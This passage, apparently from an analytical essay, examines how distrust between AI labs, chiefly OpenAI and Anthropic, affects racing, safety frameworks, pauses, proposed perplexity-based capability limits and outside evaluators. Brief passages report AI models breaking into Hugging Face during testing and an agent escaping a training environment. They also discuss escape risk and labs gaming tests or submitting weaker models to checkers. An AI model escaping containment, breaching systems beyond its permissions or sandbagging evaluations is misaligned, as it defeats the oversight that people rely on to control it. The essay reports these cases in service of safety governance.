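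A lab should cooperate when p·a + (1 − p)·b is greater than p·c + (1 − p)·d, where p is the probability that the other lab will cooperate. The lab's payoff is a if both labs cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. This condition is a version of James Coleman's rule about when to trust someone.

Suppose both labs get 10 if they are careful and 4 if they are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. A lab should then be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be. If a government fined careless labs 2 points, a careless lab would get 6 if the other was careful and 2 if it was not, and a lab would need to be only one-third sure. More trust and better incentives can therefore substitute for each other.

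But if a lone careless lab got 12 instead of 8, trust would not be enough, because even a lab certain that its rival would be careful would do best by being careless. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say a lab has no choice but to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

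Askell and colleagues also thought that their one-round example was too pessimistic. Labs deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. Trust can then build on itself, but so can distrust, since each lab may answer the other's suspicion with more of its own. They admitted that real agreements are often too vague for anyone to be certain that a lab has broken one. They also noted that drug companies value speed but don't race to sell untested drugs, most likely because regulation and lawsuits make unsafe products expensive. Their employer had a stake in the argument, since it presented itself as a lab that would cooperate. Amanda Askell later moved to Anthropic.

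The more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other over time as they choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader waits for safety research to catch up because racing would endanger too much future profit.

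For example, suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut their profit growth to 10 percent a year. Both would be better off slowing down together if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10 percent a year, though either might still be tempted to speed up alone.

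At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable. Two firms with the same technology and the same fears could race or hold back, depending on what each expected the other to do. Distrust between labs could therefore do the most damage at these levels of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their older model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risks. Real labs can react, and openness would let them catch cheating early, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

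### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

The best test of the third premise came in 2022, when Anthropic had a chatbot it could have released before ChatGPT. Perrigo reported that the company, which then had about 50 employees, finished training it in the summer. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring. Amodei decided to keep testing the model internally to avoid starting a race. He told Perrigo that he suspected this was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and compared it to a prisoner's dilemma in which responsible companies lose out in the market.

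In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. This account is flattering to a company that markets itself as careful, although Anthropic had mentioned the decision to wait as early as March 2023. It may also have had practical reasons for waiting. ChatGPT suffered frequent outages and probably cost OpenAI millions of dollars a week to run, an expense that a company of 50 people might have struggled to afford.

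Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude also could have gained little more than a few months. ChatGPT came out about three months after Claude was ready by Perrigo's account, or perhaps six by Anthropic's. And a chatbot from an unknown company might not have started a race at all, since Meta had released one a few months before ChatGPT and it flopped.

In October 2023, Altman complained to Helen Toner about a paper published by CSET, her research center. The paper cited Anthropic's delay as an example of a costly signal, a statement or action that is believable because the sender gives something up to make it or would lose something by backing down. Once outsiders heard about the delay, it could show them what kind of company Anthropic was. But it could not reassure competitors who didn't know about it, and Anthropic did not publicly describe its decision until months after ChatGPT had started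 the race.

OpenAI may have known about Claude without knowing that Anthropic planned to hold it back. When Anthropic posted its views on safety on LessWrong in March 2023, a commenter wrote that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do. He guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If he was right, Anthropic sped up the race just by building Claude, even without releasing it. Another commenter replied that Anthropic still deserved credit for resisting the temptation to launch first, and that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision.

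Accounts of ChatGPT's origins partly support the guess. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times article from early 2023, reported that in mid-November an OpenAI executive told employees to release a chatbot in two weeks. Some of the company's leaders worried that rivals might launch chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they also wanted feedback to improve it. The article doesn't name the rivals.

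Other accounts don't mention rival labs' chatbots. Forbes reported in February 2023, in an excerpt quoted by Willison (2025), that Altman had shelved the chatbot the previous fall to work on more specialized products. He revived it in November after those failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that the executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release it. All of these accounts could be true, and together they suggest that fear of competitors affected the timing of the release, but nobody has shown that Anthropic was the competitor OpenAI feared.

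It is also unclear whether OpenAI cut back on safety to launch first. Two weeks was very little time to prepare ChatGPT for the public, and users soon found ways around some of its safeguards. But OpenAI based ChatGPT on an older model and held back the more powerful GPT-4 until March. It also gave ChatGPT more freedom with sensitive subjects than its image generator, DALL-E 2, partly because Altman and other executives had found DALL-E 2's restrictions heavy-handed. That choice came from a disagreement about how cautious a product should be and had little to do with a race.

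### The hostility between Altman and Amodei in 2026

By 2026 the leaders of the two labs were insulting each other in public. Amodei told colleagues that the lawsuit between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting Donald Trump "evil", according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. He also compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Anthropic's Super Bowl ads did not name OpenAI but mocked its decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

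The worst exchange came in late February, over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In the leaked post that called OpenAI "mendacious", Amodei also dismissed the company's messaging as "safety theater" and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Altman had recently called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl ads "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak". Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from two leaders who got on so badly.

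These remarks are excellent evidence of distrust, since each man accused the other's company of dishonesty, but they are weaker evidence of enmity as Armstrong and colleagues defined it. An argument about advertising is a poor guide to whether Amodei would regard a safe AGI from OpenAI as a disaster. The quarrel over the Pentagon is more relevant, because it was partly about what a government might do with an AI that worked as intended. But Altman supported Amodei's call that September to slow down AI development, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought Anthropic's success would be as bad as a catastrophe.

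The two companies also had commercial reasons to compete. At the time of Goldman's article, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion, and Anthropic's had nearly tripled in two months to more than $19 billion. According to a Reuters report in Inside Retail, Anthropic's growth demoralized some OpenAI employees, and the desire to beat Anthropic caused tension inside OpenAI. Reuters also reported that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the obligations of a listed company.

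Some actions that look like the result of hostility might have happened even if the companies' leaders had liked each other. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch and rushed out AI products, and nobody has suggested that it did so because it distrusted Altman. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pause pledge in 2026, but any successful rival would have put it under similar pressure. Showing that distrust mattered would require evidence that a lab took a risk because it did not believe a particular competitor's promises. No document showing this has become public. The closest case is Amodei's departure from OpenAI, which led a group that no longer believed Altman to build a competing lab.

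### Would other companies have raced anyway?

Defenders of the safety-minded labs often reply that powerful companies would have built these models anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Meta had released two AI systems in the months before ChatGPT, including Galactica, which it withdrew after three days. In early 2023 the Chinese company Baidu was already planning to release a chatbot in March.

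Hao's book casts doubt on this. She reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, proposed combining the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear use. Hao concludes that other companies and investors did not invest heavily in large models until OpenAI had shown that people wanted them.

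If she is right, safety-minded researchers did speed up AI, but much of this happened before the split of 2020. Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao writes that when OpenAI was about to receive 10,000 advanced chips from Microsoft, he insisted on using all of them at once to train GPT-3, while some colleagues wanted to grow the models gradually. He thought OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but delay its release to allow time to make it safe. GPT-3 then led researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for more computing power. The people who later fell out had done this together, so the criticism applies more to their shared plan than to the collapse of trust between them.

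Some of them also thought that building early could be safer. If researchers waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, someone might later use them all at once and produce a sudden jump in capability. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that this effect looked real in hindsight. He guessed that reducing it had done more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that training larger models also led companies to make more chips and build more data centers, which added to the surplus the labs claimed to be reducing. Christiano's guess is hard to check because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without GPT-3.

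### Did Anthropic speed up the race or make it safer?

Critics of Anthropic say that a lab selling some of the best models in the world adds to the competitive pressure on other labs, whatever its founders intended. In 2023 Claude could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 Anthropic released an early version of an agent that could operate a computer. One of the company's harshest critics concedes that neither was a major advance on what other labs could do. But when two labs are nearly tied for the lead, neither can pause without expecting the other to take its customers. In March 2023 a commenter on LessWrong was already worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI development by racing each other.

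Anthropic argues that safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers may not appear in weaker ones. It warned in 2023 that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei told Perrigo that the company could start a "race to the top", in which its safety commitments would put pressure on competitors to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that competition is welcome if safer technology makes more money.

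Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much good a careful newcomer would have to do. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, a third team lowers everyone's safety level from 1/2 to 1/3. If the newcomer's research made precautions slow all three teams by a third less, skill would matter more relative to safety. This would have the same effect as raising μ to 1.5, and the safety level would return to 1/2. To offset its entry in this way, Anthropic would have to greatly reduce how much precautions slow its rivals as well as itself, which requires it to share its methods and them to use those methods. Its record of publishing safety research supports the argument that it could do this, but nobody has measured how much the research reduces the slowdown at other labs.

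Anthropic can also point to decisions it made after the race began. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave selected companies access so they could improve their defenses first, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*. About two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with strong safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #172*. This delay was more useful than the one in 2022 because people outside the company knew about the danger and had time to prepare. But Anthropic could choose how to handle the model only because it had built it, and critics would say that building it led a less careful lab to produce a similar model sooner.

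## Effects on shared safety standards

A lab that fears a careless rival can try to stay ahead of it or get it to follow the same safety rules. Labs can share a rule in different senses. It may be a norm, which people at each lab follow because they think it is right and expect others to follow it too. One lab may have copied it from another to attract recruits or satisfy a regulator. Or the labs may have promised each other to follow it and agreed to let someone check that they do.

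A lab can copy a good idea even from a company it considers dishonest. A norm can survive some distrust, but people have less reason to follow a burdensome one once they think their rivals are only pretending to follow it. Agreements with inspections suit parties that expect each other to cheat, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. By December 2026 the frontier labs shared norms and had copied policies from one another, but no known agreement let an outsider check every lab's safeguards.

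### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities they could handle with their current safeguards, and when they would stop until their safeguards improved. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

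Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's framework did appear that quickly, but DeepMind's took eight months. The timing doesn't prove that either company was copying Anthropic, because the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, days after DeepMind released its own.

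In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks rivalry spreads good practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He names no company or practice, and the story makes his own lab look good.

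Rivalry probably did help, however, because labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety, and the splits gave dissatisfied researchers more places to go. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August 2026 that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company didn't pause some of its work. But recruits can usually see only what a lab publishes, so this competition gives labs more reason to write a good policy than to follow it.

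California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. California can fine a lab up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. California's law also lets a lab rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law makes changes public but doesn't set how strict the framework must be.

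### Rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

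The clause makes sense for some dangers. If one company already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, a terrorist will use that one, and a second lab's safeguards achieve less. But the same reasoning works badly for loss of control, because each lab's model could escape on its own. Suppose five labs each run a 10 percent risk that their model escapes, and the risks are independent. The first lab adds 10 percentage points to the overall risk and the fifth adds fewer than 7, so each later lab can say it adds less than the one before. Together, the five labs create a 41 percent chance that at least one model escapes.

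OpenAI would also judge its rival's safeguards itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Leaders who distrust a competitor will find it easier to conclude that its safeguards aren't comparable.

Other labs had attached similar conditions to their policies. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its commitments if other developers weren't following comparable ones, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. If every lab reserves the right to relax its policy when another does, one careless company can lead all the others to weaken theirs.

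### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy was firmer than OpenAI's clause, though its wording was somewhat open to interpretation. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says the company removed this pledge because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the pledge because of what it expected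 competitors to do. Although this resembles distrust, Anthropic accused nobody of planning to break a promise, and an honest competitor that had never promised to pause would have posed the same problem.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the rewrite. When Anthropic announced it in February, the company said its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. RAND, a research organization, had described the highest standard of protection against theft by spies as "currently not possible". Mowshowitz thought blaming the change on competitive pressure left a lot out but wasn't wrong.

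Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Such controls would greatly reduce the need to trust a lab's leaders. For its own models at that level, Anthropic plans the more modest step of recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behavior.

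The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress by doing AI research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, delaying its work if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
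| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay its work until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Distrust matters most here, because the more Anthropic doubts what other labs say about their safeguards, the less likely it is to have the "strong evidence" that would oblige it to wait. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

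Uncertainty has the opposite effect under OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must keep its requirements until it confirms that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic is obliged to delay only once it confirms that its rivals are careful. On paper, OpenAI's clause is therefore safer when companies don't know what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's defenders can reply that Anthropic has always been free to pause. It amended the policy in April to make this clear, and now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But competitors can't rely on Anthropic to pause when it isn't required to.

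The rewrite may also have weakened the norm that labs should bind themselves at all, since labs that copy one another's stricter rules can also copy looser ones. Mowshowitz reported that some outsiders now considered labs' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't.

### The Pentagon dispute

Days after Anthropic announced the rewrite, another standard came under pressure. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Altman publicly backed Anthropic's position and said OpenAI had the same limits.

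On February 27, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can stop military contractors from using a company's products. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI said it had obtained what Anthropic wanted. It said the contract reflected both limits, that it would keep control of its models' safeguards, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Altman later admitted that he had rushed the deal and that it looked opportunistic. OpenAI negotiated stricter wording on surveillance.

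In his leaked post, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI had accepted the deal to placate its employees, whereas Anthropic wanted to prevent abuses. He later apologized for the tone. Goldman pointed out that in 2024 OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies. This supports Amodei's doubts about how firm OpenAI's limits were, although Anthropic was selling to the Pentagon too.

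Part of the dispute was over the contract's terms. OpenAI's contract relied heavily on existing law to define what the military could do, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Amodei could have believed everything Altman said and still thought the contract too weak. But he also thought Altman was misrepresenting it, and OpenAI could have reduced that suspicion by letting an independent lawyer read the whole contract.

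Both companies claimed to hold the same norm, but neither had promised the other to refuse a customer that rejected that norm. The Pentagon could therefore punish one and sign with the other. A promise between them probably would not have changed the result, since xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### The July letter and the pauses

Many of the labs' employees agreed more readily than their chief executives did. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including senior researchers, signed the July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan counted more than 1,300 signatories, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gave 1,134, perhaps an earlier count.

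The letter is good evidence of a norm shared across companies. It was fairly easy to sign, because people can want the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them. Signing it did not commit any employer to anything. According to Axios, the frontier companies had all settled on the "anodyne" word "pacing". Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that pacing should mean the companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

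In August, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about whether they needed more time. Kahn reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. OpenAI was tightening its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and making it harder for them to reach the internet during tests. It also slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there.

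Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic was usually the more cautious of the two in public. Both companies could have been right, because they were judging different models. But each company assessed its own models, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards than OpenAI or a more lenient standard.

OpenAI's pause is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can restrain a lab even when competitors don't trust each other. OpenAI held back a valuable model under its own rule, although Anthropic had promised nothing in return. Toner, who had little reason to flatter Altman, called the pause a positive sign. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Although that may be a good reason to update it, it is hard to hold a lab to limits that it revises just as its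 models reach them.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release protects the public from misuse, but a lab may still use the model internally to build the next one. The two companies paused different things at different times, and each could resume when it chose, so neither could base its plans on the other's restraint.

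### Proposals to limit capability

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits to make their restraint easier to compare. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

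To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability p that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. A lower limit on perplexity therefore caps how well a model can predict text.

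Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, though he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Publishing them despite this disadvantage made the proposal more credible than another statement of principle would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given up a great deal to be free to criticize OpenAI, thanked Pachocki and remarked that Anthropic had shared less.

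On November 30, Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

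Anthropic's answer came on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but had three objections to using loss as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code.
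- Labs could easily game it.
- It would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

A lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the computing power it saved on reinforcement learning. It would have kept its promise, but its finished model might be more dangerous than one that broke the limit. Kaplan's first and last objections would still apply even if he believed every number OpenAI published, so they are substantive disagreements. His worry about gaming is at least partly about trust, since it would matter much less if labs followed the spirit of the rule.

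A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quoted doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A limit on perplexity would catch many of those improvements, which a limit on chips would miss.

Within two weeks, two companies whose leaders had called each other dishonest had exchanged data that labs rarely share. That is much more cooperation than the race model predicts for hostile teams. But the exchange did not oblige either company to stop anything, and the companies had not agreed on what the limits were for. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, called for common measurements and incident reports, but also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals, with people remaining part of the process. Amodei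 wants "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These positions may be compatible, depending on how much people would still have to do.

### What checks could replace trust

Labs could check a perplexity limit only if they all measured perplexity on the same text. OpenAI had used its own code, which other labs can't see. An independent group could keep a secret collection of text and test every lab's models on it. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a lab near a capability limit would want its model to score badly. The testers couldn't tell from the score whether the lab had given them its best model, so they would need another way to check.

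Anthropic's main proposal for this kind of problem is to put outside evaluators inside the labs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it planned to give evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents, and track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

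METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of outside assessment. METR used a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so outsiders could not check METR's judgment without seeing it. The public still had to trust METR instead of trusting Anthropic on some questions, but this is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favorable answer.

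Evaluators also have to be independent of the people they are checking. Under Anthropic's policy, the outside experts who review its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. The rule is unusually personal, but sensible because some people in the field lived together before they became rivals. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. As of February, the company's models did not yet require such a review.

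The table compares what outsiders could learn under each proposal.

| Proposal | What outsiders could check | What would depend on good faith |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Whether OpenAI announced a change | Its judgment of the rival's safeguards and of the overall risk |
| Anthropic's commitments about competitors | Whether it matched the safeguards that others had published | How much evidence it demanded before accepting that a commitment applied |
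| Limits on perplexity | A model's score on a secret text | Whether the lab submitted its best model, and what it did in later training |
| Evaluators inside labs | Records, systems and safety practices | Whether the lab showed them everything important and acted on their findings |

Even an evaluator that catches every violation deters cheating only if labs lose something by getting caught. Suppose a lab gains 10 if it crosses a limit undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. On average, it loses by cheating if the chance of getting caught is above 25 percent. If the loss is only 10, the evaluator must catch more than half of all violations. Altman and Brockman have not proposed a penalty, so for now a lab that crossed a limit would mainly risk damaging its reputation and losing staff.

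Amodei wants legislation to fill this gap. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and the general pace of AI development. A law would apply even to labs that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Labs would have to trust the government to enforce it fairly instead of trusting one another's promises, which may be difficult for Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute.
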